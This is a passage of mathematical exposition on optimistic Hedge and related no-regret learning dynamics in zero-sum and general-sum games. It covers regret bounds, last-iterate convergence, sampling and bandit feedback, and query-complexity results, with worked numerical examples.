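In round 1 there are no earlier payoffs, so $Ay_0$ and $A^\top x_0$ count as zero. Each player guesses that the next payoffs will equal the latest ones and adds this guess to the running totals. One round later, the update subtracts the guess and adds the true payoffs.

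Over rounds 1 to $T$ the guesses therefore cancel, apart from the last one. From the update,

$$\ln\frac{x_{T+1,i}}{x_{T+1,k}} - \ln\frac{x_{1,i}}{x_{1,k}} = \eta T\big((A\bar y_T)_i - (A\bar y_T)_k\big) + \eta\big((Ay_T)_i - (Ay_T)_k\big),$$

where $\bar y_T$ is the plain mean. This is the pairwise identity for plain Hedge plus a single term from the last round, and that term is never larger than $\eta$. If no log-ratio has changed by more than $K$, any two rows earn payoffs against $\bar y_T$ that differ by at most $(K+\eta)/(\eta T)$. When the equilibrium is fully mixed, every row must then earn nearly the value of the game, and so the gap is at most $2(K+\eta)/(\eta T)$. In Matching Pennies $K$ grows like $\sqrt T$ under plain Hedge. Under optimistic Hedge the relative entropy from a fully mixed, unique equilibrium falls instead of rising, so $K$ stays bounded.

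The table repeats the Matching Pennies run from earlier, with a learning rate of 1 and a start at 0.7 and 0.4, and adds the optimistic version.

| Round | Plain Hedge: gap of this round | Plain Hedge: gap of the average | Optimistic: gap of this round | Optimistic: gap of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.264 | 0.206 |
| 9 | 0.589 | 0.226 | 0.160 | 0.058 |
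| 13 | 0.699 | 0.126 | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| 17 | 0.705 | 0.099 | 0.027 | 0.037 |

The optimistic players spiral inward, and by round 17 their current strategies have a smaller gap than their averages. Both players' log-odds tend to zero, so the right side of the identity must approach the distance from the starting log-odds, 0.847 and −0.405, to zero. The gap of the average therefore approaches $(0.847+0.405)/(2T) = 0.626/T$, while the gap of the current strategies shrinks by roughly 30% per round in the long run.

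### How the players' errors cancel

In the log-ratio argument, $K$ can be very large when the equilibrium gives some action a tiny probability, and it has no bound when the equilibrium leaves an action out. A regret argument avoids both problems.

Write $g_t = Ay_t$, and let $h_t$ be the strategy that plain Hedge would use in round $t$ after the same payoffs. Then $h_1 = x_1$, $h_{t+1}$ is proportional to $h_t e^{\eta g_t}$, and the strategy actually played, $x_t$, is proportional to $h_t e^{\eta g_{t-1}}$. For any fixed strategy $p$, the relative-entropy calculation for plain Hedge gives the change from $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,h_t)$ to $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,h_{t+1})$. Doing the same calculation with $x_t$ in place of $p$, subtracting, and summing over rounds yields

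$$\eta\sum_{t=1}^T (p-x_t)^\top g_t = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_1) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,h_{T+1}) + \sum_{t=1}^T\Big[\mathrm{KL}(x_t\,\|\,h_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(x_t\,\|\,h_t)\Big].$$

For plain Hedge, $x_t = h_t$ and the bracket is $\eta$ times the curvature term. For optimistic Hedge, the positive part of the bracket comes from guessing the payoffs wrong. Since $h_{t+1}$ is proportional to $x_t e^{\eta(g_t - g_{t-1})}$, this part is zero if the payoffs didn't change, and by Hoeffding's lemma it is at most $\eta^2 r_t^2/8$, where $r_t$ is the range of $g_t - g_{t-1}$ across actions. The negative part reduces the bracket when the learner has moved ahead of plain Hedge.

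Two standard inequalities turn that credit into a statement about movement. Let $\|\cdot\|_1$ be the sum of absolute values. Pinsker's inequality bounds relative entropy below by half the squared distance in this norm, and combined with the triangle inequality it gives

$$\tfrac14\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|_1^2 \le \mathrm{KL}(x_t\,\|\,h_t) + \mathrm{KL}(x_{t-1}\,\|\,h_t) .$$

The last term is the previous round's guessing cost, so each guessing cost enters the sum at most twice. Dividing by $\eta$, and starting from the uniform strategy, the row player's regret satisfies

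$$\mathrm{Reg}^x_T \le \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{4}\sum_{t=1}^T r_t^2 - \frac{1}{4\eta}\sum_{t=2}^T\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|_1^2 .$$

In *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015) named inequalities of this form RVU, for "regret bounded by variation in utilities", and proved this one with matching constants.

So far the opponent could be anyone. In a game, though, the row player's payoffs change only because the column player moves. With entries between 0 and 1, $r_t \le \|y_t - y_{t-1}\|_1$ from round 2 on. The column player's movement thus costs the row player at most $\frac{\eta}{4}\|y_t-y_{t-1}\|_1^2$, and the column player's own regret bound contains the same squared movement with the factor $-\frac{1}{4\eta}$. For $\eta \le 1$ the credit covers the cost. Only round 1 is left over, when the players had no payoffs to guess from, and it adds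 at most $\eta/4$ per player. Since the gap of the averages is the sum of the regrets divided by $T$,

$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T,\bar y_T) \le \frac1T\left(\frac{L}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\right) \qquad\text{for } \eta \le 1 .$$

At $\eta = 1$ this bound is $(L+\tfrac12)/T$. In a game with 10 actions per player, it guarantees a gap of 0.01 after 511 rounds, while the best bound for plain Hedge guarantees the same gap after about 46,000. If the players use different constant rates $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$, the same cancellation works whenever $\eta_x\eta_y \le 1$, so one player can use a small rate while the other uses a large one.

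The start-up term $L/\eta$ can't disappear when the learning rate is fixed. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues note in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) that the regret of optimistic Hedge with $n$ actions can reach $(\ln n)/\eta - 1$ even if the losses never change. They also report that *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) gives lower bounds for this algorithm that match the upper bound on the sum of the two players' regrets in zero-sum games.

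### How the faster rate was found

Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first result of this kind in 2011. They wanted a rule for "strongly uncoupled" players, who know neither the payoff table nor the number of actions the opponent has, and who can store only a constant number of payoff vectors and strategies. Without the memory limit, players could reconstruct the whole table, solve the game in private and play the solution from then on.

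The algorithm of Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim splits Nesterov's excessive gap technique, a gradient-based method for computing approximate equilibria, between the two players. With at most $k$ actions each, the players' average strategies after $T$ rounds have a duality gap of order $(\ln k)\,(\ln T + (\ln k)^{3/2})/T$, and against an adversary each player keeps the usual regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln k}$. Daskalakis et al. also proved that no strongly uncoupled rule can converge faster than order $1/T$. But their algorithm requires the two players to carefully interleave their steps, and they asked for a simple variant of multiplicative weights that reaches the optimal rate.

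Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, gave a small change to the update that makes the average converge faster. When both players follow their rule, it is Hedge with a constant learning rate and the latest payoff vector counted twice, and the gap of the average strategies is of order $(\ln m + \ln n)/T$. Their proof already uses one player's negative terms to cancel the other's positive ones.

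The players must cooperate, because a player who keeps a constant rate against an adversary can do badly. Suppose a player has two actions and a rate of 1, and the payoffs swap between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ every round. The optimistic player's guess is then wrong every time. After the first few rounds, the optimistic player earns about 0.31 less per round than either fixed action would, while plain Hedge at the same rate earns about 0.12 less.

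Rakhlin and Sridharan protect the player by lowering the learning rate as the payoffs vary and by mixing a $1/T^2$ share of the uniform strategy into the stored weights each round. The mixing is needed because relative entropy has no upper limit, which is also why equal weights fail under the step-by-step update. This protection adds a factor of about $\ln T$ in self-play. Against an arbitrary opponent, the player's average regret is of order $\ln(nT)/\sqrt T$, and it is smaller if the opponent moves slowly. If the opponent runs a plain Hedge-type rule with a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the optimistic player's average regret is still of order $(\ln T)/T$.

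Syrgkanis and colleagues showed that the argument works for every rule with an RVU bound, and that players can use different rules as long as the constants in their bounds are compatible. The guess can be a discounted sum of all past payoff vectors, or the mean of the last $H$, which requires a learning rate $H$ times smaller. For games with more players, they bounded the sum of the regrets by a constant too. They gave a general wrapper, based on doubling, that restores a worst-case guarantee of order $1/\sqrt T$ up to logarithms.

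### Each player's regret on its own

The gap of the averages depends only on the sum of the two regrets. A small sum could in principle hide a large positive regret for one player and a large negative one for the other. In a zero-sum game that doesn't happen if the rate is below 1. At $\eta = 1/2$, the credits exceed the costs by $3/8$ for every unit of squared movement. The sum of the regrets can't be negative, because the gap isn't, so the total squared movement of both players over the whole run is at most $(2L + \tfrac14)/\tfrac38$. Putting this back into the row player's own bound gives

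$$\mathrm{Reg}^x_T \le 2\ln m + \tfrac23 L + 0.21 \qquad\text{for every } T,$$

which is about 7.9 in the 10-by-10 game.

Outside zero-sum games, the sum of the regrets can be far below zero, and this shortcut fails. Much recent work on optimistic Hedge addresses this harder case. Syrgkanis and colleagues proved a bound of order $T^{1/4}$ on each player's regret. Chen and Peng lowered it to $T^{1/6}$ for two players, and in 2021 Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich proved a bound that grows only like $(\ln T)^4$. Ha (2026), in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, lowered this to order $\sqrt N \ln d \,\ln T$, where $N$ is the number of players and $d$ the largest number of actions, with a learning rate of order $1/(\sqrt N\ln T)$. Soon afterwards Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proved that a constant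 bound holds for all $T$. The proof relies on a nonconstructive argument, so it doesn't show how the constant grows with the size of the game.

Dagan and colleagues found that the answer depends on the number of players. With two players and $n$ actions each, any learning rate $\eta$ up to $c/n$, for some constant $c$, keeps each player's regret below $(\ln n)/\eta + \eta$ forever. This bound is of order $n\ln n$ at the largest such rate. With three players, no rate gives a bound that is polynomial in $n$. For every rate up to some constant and every large enough $n$, one player's regret reaches $2^{\Omega(n)}$ in some game, which is at least exponential in $n$. If the rate is also above roughly $n2^{-n/8}$, there is such a game in which that player's regret grows in proportion to $T$.

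With two players, one player's losses change only if the opponent moves, and the opponent moves in response to losses that the first player sets. Dagan and colleagues use this closed loop to show that each player's losses change slowly enough to be predicted well. A third player can introduce changes from outside the loop. In the bad game, two players drive each other into a cycle of period four, and a third player watches without affecting them. Suppose the watcher's first action is better than its second by $\alpha$ in the first round of the cycle, equal in the second, worse by $\alpha$ in the third and equal in the fourth. The watcher's log-ratio is still positive in the third round, so the watcher favours the first action exactly when it is worse, and loses a fixed amount in every cycle although neither action is better overall.

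For small, regular oscillations, Dagan and colleagues find that the watcher's regret changes at a rate proportional to $\tfrac12 - \cos\omega$, where $\omega$ is the angle covered per round. Optimism therefore helps if a cycle takes more than six rounds and hurts if it takes fewer. A small learning rate alone produces only slow cycles. The construction speeds them up with a chain of eight-action blocks, in which each block cycles twice as fast as the one before. The length of this chain makes the barrier exponential in $n$.

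None of these bounds improves on $(L+\tfrac12)/T$ for averages in two-player zero-sum games, and the three-player barrier doesn't apply to it. Ha's results concern how fast the joint record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion that suits general games. Averages can also converge at a $1/T$ rate in some zero-sum games with more players. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) covers any number $N$ of players in a network who play two-player games with their neighbours, with payoffs that always sum to zero. If all of them use optimistic Hedge with $\eta \le 1/(2(N-1))$, the averages form an approximate equilibrium with error at most $\frac{1}{\eta T}\sum_i \ln d_i$, where $d_i$ is the number of actions of player $i$. Changes to the rule can also remove the exponential dependence in general games. Ha lists a method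 with higher-order predictions whose regret is of order $N^3(\ln d)^2$ for all $T$, and *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports constant regret for an adaptive version.

### Do the strategies themselves converge?

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the strategies of optimistic Hedge players who start from uniform approach the equilibrium if it is unique and the learning rate is small enough. Uniqueness is a mild condition, since a table with entries drawn at random from a continuous distribution has a unique equilibrium with probability 1. In their proof, the relative entropy from equilibrium falls by at least order $\eta^3$ per round until play is near the equilibrium, where a local stability argument completes the proof.

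That proof did not make clear how small the rate must be. Hadiji and Sachs (2026), in *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes*, showed that convergence depends on the product of the two players' rates. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the dynamics has finitely many fixed points, $\eta_x\eta_y \le 2/3$ guarantees convergence to an equilibrium from any fully mixed start. This condition isn't sharp. In Matching Pennies, linearising the update around the equilibrium, where each player plays each action half the time, gives a threshold of $4/3$ for the product. At that threshold the players' strategies cycle with a period of exactly six rounds.

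Convergence can nevertheless be extremely slow. A 2024 result of Cai, Farina and co-workers shows that for every $T$ there is a 2-by-2 game in which the strategies of round $T$ still have a gap above a fixed constant. Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain why. Near the boundary, where some probabilities are tiny, even a large change in the log-ratios barely changes the strategies. Successive payoff vectors are then almost identical, so the optimistic correction, which is the difference between them, almost vanishes. The players then circle the equilibrium without getting much closer to it, much as in the continuous-time process. Play spends a long time in such regions when the equilibrium lies near the boundary. Lazarsfeld and colleagues simulated two games for 1,500 rounds with a learning rate of 0.2. Play converged quickly when both equilibrium strategies were $(0.5, 0.5)$ and much more slowly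 when both were $(0.9, 0.1)$.

If the equilibrium is unique and fully mixed, and $\delta$ is its smallest probability, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the relative entropy falls exponentially over time, but that the number of rounds needed to halve it can grow exponentially with $1/\delta$. A matching lower bound shows that convergence can actually be this slow. Using the best round so far helps only partly. In 2-by-2 games, some round among the first $T$ has a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, but in some games every round up to $T$ stays far from equilibrium in relative entropy. The bound of $(L+\tfrac12)/T$ on the gap of the averages holds for every $\delta$.

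In a scheme by Cai and colleagues, each player runs optimistic Hedge privately but plays the running mean of its private strategies. The payoff vector it observes, $\bar g_t$, is therefore a response to the opponent's mean, while the algorithm needs the response to the opponent's latest private strategy. Because payoffs are linear, the player can recover that vector exactly as $t\,\bar g_t - (t-1)\,\bar g_{t-1}$. The private strategies thus evolve as if the players had used them, and the played strategies have a gap of at most $2L/T$ in every round $T$ when the learning rate is $1/2$. Over $T$ rounds, the total that either player could have gained by best-responding every time grows only like $\ln T$. The recovery works only if both players follow the scheme. A player who sees more regret than the scheme allows can switch to an ordinary no-regret rule.

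### What limits a uniform average

An average that counts every round equally can't do better than order $1/T$ in general, however good the later strategies are. Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Average- and Last-Iterate Lower Bounds for Optimistic Matrix Mirror-Prox*, show this with a classical two-action game inside a quantum one. A table with the same property and entries between 0 and 1 is

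| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1 |
| Down | 0 | 1/2 |

Up is always better for the row player, and Left is always better for the column player. The gap is half the probability of Down plus half the probability of Right, so the averaged strategies have a gap equal to the mean of the per-round gaps. Uniform starting strategies have a gap of $1/2$. Even if both players jumped to the equilibrium in round 2 and stayed there, the average after $T$ rounds would still have a gap of $1/(2T)$.

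The obstacle is how the average weights the rounds, and giving later rounds more weight can remove it. In the 17-round optimistic run above, weights proportional to the round number reduced the average's gap from 0.037 to 0.011. For plain Hedge, whose later strategies are worse, the same weights increased the gap.

A solver that isn't playing the game can converge faster still. Each round of play is equivalent to one matrix-vector query, in which the solver submits a pair $(x,y)$ and receives $Ay$ and $A^\top x$. To reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, plain Hedge needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries and optimistic Hedge needs $1/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms. Nemirovski and Nesterov achieved $1/\varepsilon$ with other methods about twenty years ago, and nobody improved on it until Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026) reached $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$ in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with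 Fewer Matrix-Vector Products*. They then reached $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, again up to logarithmic factors, in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (2026). Kornowski and Shamir's lower bound for deterministic algorithms has the same exponent, so such algorithms can improve on this by at most logarithmic factors. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, $1/\varepsilon$ is a million and $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ is ten thousand.

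This is consistent with the limit of Daskalakis and colleagues, which applies to strongly uncoupled players. Those players learn only from the strategies they play, all of which count toward their regret, and they can't store what they learn about the payoff table. A solver can query any pair of strategies and remember the answers. The algorithm of Karmarkar and colleagues replaces the game with a sequence of easier ones, each with a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. Within each one, it makes an assumption about how the payoffs behave, under which any query that fails to make progress reveals something new about the table. The amount left to learn is limited, so few queries can fail. The count covers only queries, and Karmarkar and colleagues leave open whether the method also saves running time.

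## What changes when players draw actions at random and see only the results?

So far, each player has learned what each action would earn on average against the opponent's mixed strategy. In actual play, the row player draws a row $i_t$ from $x_t$, the column player draws a column $j_t$ from $y_t$, and an onlooker sees only those two actions. The averaged strategy $\bar x_T$ is the mean of the probabilities $x_t$ over the first $T$ rounds, while the observed frequency $\tilde x_T$ is the share of those rounds in which each row was drawn. The learning rate is constant from here on, except where stated.

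### Frequencies and averaged strategies

Suppose first that the players update as before and draw actions only in order to play them. Against the column player's observed frequencies, row $i$ earns

$$(A\tilde y_T)_i = (A\bar y_T)_i + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big(A_{i j_t} - (Ay_t)_i\big).$$

Each term of the sum averages to zero over the draw of $j_t$, whatever happened before, so the sum is a martingale. Its terms also span a range of at most 1. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then says that the mean of the terms exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$. It doesn't require the rounds to be independent, which matters below, where the draws influence later strategies. Applying it to all $m$ rows and $n$ columns gives, with probability at least $1-p$,

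$$\mathrm{gap}(\tilde x_T,\tilde y_T) \;\le\; \mathrm{gap}(\bar x_T,\bar y_T) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln((m+n)/p)}{T}} .$$

In a 10-by-10 game with $T = 10{,}000$ and $p = 0.01$, the added term is 0.039. The best guarantee for the averaged strategies was 0.021, so the guarantee for the frequencies is 0.060.

Better learning can't remove this sampling error. If both players show heads with probability 1/2 in every round of Matching Pennies, their averaged strategies have no gap, but the frequencies of the actions they draw still have an average gap of about $0.8/\sqrt T$, or 0.008 after 10,000 rounds. The faster $1/T$ rate of optimistic Hedge therefore applies only to the averaged strategies, so someone solving a game by computer should store the probabilities.

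Drawing actions from a known equilibrium yields simple strategies. *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling* (2013) proves that in a game with $n$ players and $m$ actions each, some set of $k$ draws per player has frequencies that form an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium if $k \ge 8(\ln m + \ln n - \ln\varepsilon + \ln 8)/\varepsilon^2$. With two players, a million actions each and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 15,100 draws per player are enough. For zero-sum games, the inequality above lowers this to about 2,900.

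### Updating on the opponent's draws

A player who sees the opponent's action but not the mixed strategy behind it can update on the action itself:

$$x_{t+1,i} \propto x_{t,i}\,e^{\eta A_{i j_t}}, \qquad\quad y_{t+1,j} \propto y_{t,j}\,e^{-\eta A_{i_t j}} .$$

The pairwise identity then holds exactly, with the observed frequencies in place of the averaged strategy:

$$\ln\frac{x_{T+1,i}}{x_{T+1,k}} - \ln\frac{x_{1,i}}{x_{1,k}} = \eta T\big((A\tilde y_T)_i - (A\tilde y_T)_k\big).$$

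In Matching Pennies, the row player's log-odds of playing heads rise by $\eta$ each time the column player shows heads and fall by $\eta$ each time the column player shows tails. At $\eta = 0.1$, seeing 30 more heads than tails turns even odds into odds of about 20 to 1.

The regret identity also holds for each player against the opponent's actual draws, but the payoffs no longer cancel when the two regrets are added. The row player's regret contains $x_t^\top A e_{j_t}$, the average payoff of $x_t$ against the drawn column, where $e_j$ is the strategy that always plays $j$. The column player's regret contains $e_{i_t}^\top A y_t$. From uniform starts, the bound on the gap of the frequencies becomes

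$$\mathrm{gap}(\tilde x_T,\tilde y_T) \;\le\; \frac{L}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{4} + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big(x_t^\top A e_{j_t} - e_{i_t}^\top A y_t\big).$$

Both payoffs in the last sum have the mean $x_t^\top A y_t$, so their expected difference is zero. The expected gap of the frequencies therefore has the same bound as the gap in exact play. With probability at least $1-p$, the extra sampling term is at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/p)/T}$, which is 0.021 in the example. This bound doesn't depend on the number of actions. The total is 0.043, lower than the 0.060 for players who ignore the draws. If the column player shows heads too often, the row player now reacts to the excess.

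Sampling also reduces the computation in each round. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an exact update takes about two million multiplications, while a sampled update reads only one row and one column, or 2,000 entries. *Quantum Speedups for Zero-Sum Games via Improved Dynamic Gibbs Sampling* (2023) uses a sampled scheme like this that reaches error $\varepsilon$ with failure probability $\alpha$ after order $\ln(mn/\alpha)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. *Quantum algorithms for zero-sum games* (2019) notes that after $t$ rounds each player's record has at most $t$ non-zero entries. A quantum computer can draw from the exponential weights without reading a whole row, so the running time grows only as the square root of $m+n$.

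### When a player sees only the payoff of the chosen action

Often a player learns only what the chosen action earned. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machines, or one-armed bandits, of the original problem. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adapted Hedge to it with an algorithm called Exp3. The player fills in the missing payoffs with estimates. If the chosen action $i_t$ earned $r_t$, then

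$$\hat g_{t,i} = \begin{cases} r_t/x_{t,i} & \text{if } i = i_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Dividing the observed payoff by the probability of the action played makes the payoff estimate correct on average for every action. For example, an action with probability 0.01 and payoff 0.5 gets an estimate of 50 about once in a hundred rounds and zero in the rest, which averages to 0.5.

The price is variance. For small learning rates, the curvature term is about $\eta/2$ times the variance of the payoffs across the player's actions. The mean square of the estimates, weighted by the current strategy over $N$ actions with true payoffs $g_i$, is

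$$\sum_{i=1}^N x_{t,i}\cdot\frac{g_i^2}{x_{t,i}} = \sum_{i=1}^N g_i^2 \;\le\; N .$$

When players see only the results of the actions they draw, the variance of their payoff estimates can reach about $N$, compared with at most 1/4 when all payoffs are visible. The curvature term can therefore reach about $\eta N/2$ instead of $\eta/8$. Balancing this term against the start-up term $(\ln N)/(\eta T)$ gives an average regret of $\sqrt{2N(\ln N)/T}$, which is $2\sqrt N$ times Hedge's $\sqrt{(\ln N)/(2T)}$.

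This calculation is rigorous for losses, but a very large estimated gain can make the exponential factor enormous. Exp3 therefore plays the uniform strategy with a small probability $\gamma$ and uses the learning rate $\gamma/N$. Estimates then cannot exceed $N/\gamma$, so the logarithm of a weight rises by at most 1 per round. Auer and colleagues proved that the expected regret is at most $2.63\sqrt{TN\ln N}$ when the player tunes $\gamma$ to $T$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.126 per round, compared with 0.011 when the player sees every payoff.

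No algorithm can avoid the factor $\sqrt N$. In the lower-bound proof of Auer and colleagues, one action gives reward 1 with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$, for a small $\varepsilon$, and the others with probability $1/2$. Detecting the difference takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries of an action, and the player doesn't know which of the $N$ actions to try. Any learner's regret is therefore at least of order $\sqrt{NT}$.

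When two such learners play each other, both regrets contain the realised payoff $A_{i_t j_t}$, which cancels when the regrets are added. The gap of the observed frequencies is therefore exactly the sum of the two average regrets. A bound on expected regret against one fixed action isn't enough to bound this gap, because the best action depends on how the draws turned out. Auer and colleagues give a variant whose average regret is of order $\sqrt{N\ln(NT/p)/T}$ with probability $1-p$, even against an opponent who reacts to the player's draws. Its constants are large, so for 10 actions and $p = 0.01$, the bound on one player's average regret falls below 1 only after about 300,000 rounds.

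The log-ratios also become much less informative. The pairwise identity still holds, but with estimated payoffs, so a log-ratio is a running total of estimates and jumps whenever the player draws a rare action. If an action has a constant probability of 0.001, its estimated total after 10,000 rounds can have a standard deviation of about 3,160, or 0.32 per round, which makes the log-ratio almost useless for judging the action's payoff against the opponent's average play. A later refinement, implicit exploration, adds a small constant to the denominator $x_{t,i}$, which makes the estimates slightly too low but keeps the jumps bounded.

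### How close the played strategies can get

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that averaged play converges at the rate $t^{-1/2}$ under any bandit learner with regret of order $\sqrt t$, and that this is the best possible rate with such feedback. For the strategies the players use in round $t$, the rate depends on whether they can see each other's actions. The table gives the best known rates for the gap, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of actions.

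| What each player sees | Averages | Played strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of every action | $t^{-1}$ | $t^{-1}$ |
| Own payoff and the opponent's action | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/2}$ |
| Own payoff only | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation, $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability |

*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) identifies the obstacle behind the last row. In its 2-by-2 game, the opponent's only equilibrium strategy is to play each action half the time, and against it both of the learner's actions do equally well. The learner's own equilibrium strategy depends on whether a small entry in the payoff table is $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. If the opponent is $\delta$ away from half and half, the sign changes the learner's average payoff by an amount of order $\delta\varepsilon$, which takes about $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds to detect. An opponent whose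 strategy converges makes $\delta$ small, so the sign becomes harder to detect. If both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are about $T^{-1/4}$, then $T$ rounds are only just enough. An opponent free to play badly could keep $\delta$ at 1/2, and the learner could then detect an $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-1/2}$.

The same paper matches its lower bound with a simple scheme. Before play begins, the players share one random number that tells both of them when to explore. In those rounds they run an ordinary bandit algorithm, and in all others they play its current average strategies. If they explore with probability $t^{-1/3}$, they collect about $t^{2/3}$ rounds of data, so the error is of order $t^{-1/3}$, and exploration adds another $t^{-1/3}$ to the expected gap. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) reaches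 $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability, up to logarithms, by replacing relative entropy with a penalty that grows faster as a probability approaches zero.

Seeing the opponent's actions lets each player estimate the payoff table, but finding out how good a strategy is can still require playing bad ones. Hait and colleagues illustrate this with a 3-by-3 game in which the row player pays the column player:

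| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ |
| Row 3 | 0 | $\varepsilon$ | 0 |

Row 3 against column 3 has a gap of only $2\varepsilon$. To learn $\varepsilon$, the players must try row 2 against column 3 or row 3 against column 2, each of which has a gap of $1+\varepsilon$. The usual bandit method discards actions once they look bad, so it would discard the actions needed to learn $\varepsilon$. Hait and colleagues instead keep a small probability on every action. Their players re-solve an estimated game at the start of each phase, and each phase is twice as long as the last. With high probability, the strategies they play have a gap of order $d^2/\sqrt t$, where $d$ is the number of actions per player.

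Zhang lowered this bound in September 2026 to order $\sqrt{d/t}$, up to logarithms, at every round simultaneously. The guarantee assumes that the payoff table is fixed, that both players follow the algorithm and draw independently, and that both see the two actions and the same noisy payoff. The rate is optimal because a game with identical columns is a bandit problem with $d$ actions, where no method can do better than $\sqrt{d/t}$.

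Each phase of Zhang's algorithm aims to halve the bound on the gap. Each player plays a running average of its learning strategies that also includes the strategy from the end of the previous phase, which keeps the gap to at most 5/4 of the phase's starting bound. A correction to the exponential weights reduces the weight of any action that the learning strategy favours much more than the played strategy does, since those actions produce the noisiest estimates. The proof's constants are far from practical. With 10 actions and a failure probability of 0.01, the prescribed first phase lasts at least 65 million rounds and guarantees a gap of at most 0.625, where the maximum possible gap is 2.

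### Sampled Hedge and pure strategies

Exact Hedge stays at an equilibrium if it starts there. Hedge that updates on the opponent's draws does not. In Matching Pennies, let $a$ and $b$ be the two players' log-odds of heads. Each draw moves a log-odds by $+\eta$ or $-\eta$. To second order in $\eta$, the total relative entropy from half and half rises in an average round by

$$\frac{\eta^2}{8}\left[\frac{1}{\cosh^2(a/2)} + \frac{1}{\cosh^2(b/2)}\right].$$

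In exact play, each fraction is also multiplied by the square of the opponent's bias toward heads or tails, so the rise is zero when both players play half and half. With sampling, the rise there is $\eta^2/4$.

Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that if learning rates are constant and a game has a fully mixed equilibrium with rational probabilities, the share of rounds in which all action probabilities stay above any fixed positive level tends to zero. They also proved that in two-player games where no row or column contains the same payoff twice, if these rates are small enough, each player's strategy is almost always close to a pure one in the long run. Exact Hedge is only known to approach the boundary, where at least one action is rare.

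The players' action frequencies still approach equilibrium. The argument that exact Hedge is fictitious play with vanishing errors carries over, because each strategy is nearly a best response to the opponent's observed frequencies and the noise from single draws averages out. In Bailey and colleagues' simulation of Matching Pennies, both players started by choosing each action with probability 1/2. Within 3,000 rounds their strategies had moved to the corners of the strategy space, where they stayed near one corner for long stretches before switching to the next. These long stays keep regret low, because a player adds almost no regret while barely changing strategy. In 90 random games with 10 to 40 actions per player and 20,000 rounds each, regret grew like a power of $T$ with an exponent between 0.33 and 0.73, mostly near 1/2.

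A rough estimate for Matching Pennies supports this. A player whose probabilities are far from half and half almost always draws the same action, so sampling matters only while a player is switching actions. Each switch raises $|a|+|b|$ by $\eta$ on average, as in exact play, with a random spread of about $2\sqrt\eta$. The spread averages out over many switches, so the gap of the frequencies is near $1/\sqrt{2T}$ in the long run.

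Noise in the payoffs has a similar effect even if the players don't sample. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) adds random shocks to a continuous-time family of rules that includes Hedge. In every game, at any noise level, each player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time. In zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, the expected distance from equilibrium grows without limit, although individual runs may come back to the middle.

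*Survival of the strictest* (2021) proves that lowering the learning rate doesn't make a mixed equilibrium stable either. Under Hedge and related rules with noisy feedback, no schedule of rates ensures that play starting near a mixed equilibrium stays close and converges to it with high probability. *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging* (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2016) shows that play can converge to a pure equilibrium in which each player has a single best response. Suppose players start near such an equilibrium and update on drawn actions, with small rates whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. Their strategies then converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired, and the distance shrinks exponentially in the sum of the rates.

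## Does a small payoff error mean the average is close to an equilibrium strategy?

A small payoff error does not guarantee that the average is close to an equilibrium strategy. Suppose one row pays $1/2 + d$ and the other pays $1/2$, whichever column the opponent picks. The row player's only equilibrium strategy is to play the better row every time. A player who always plays the worse row is as far from that strategy as possible, yet loses only $d$ per round. If $d = 0.001$, every strategy in this game has a payoff error below 0.01.

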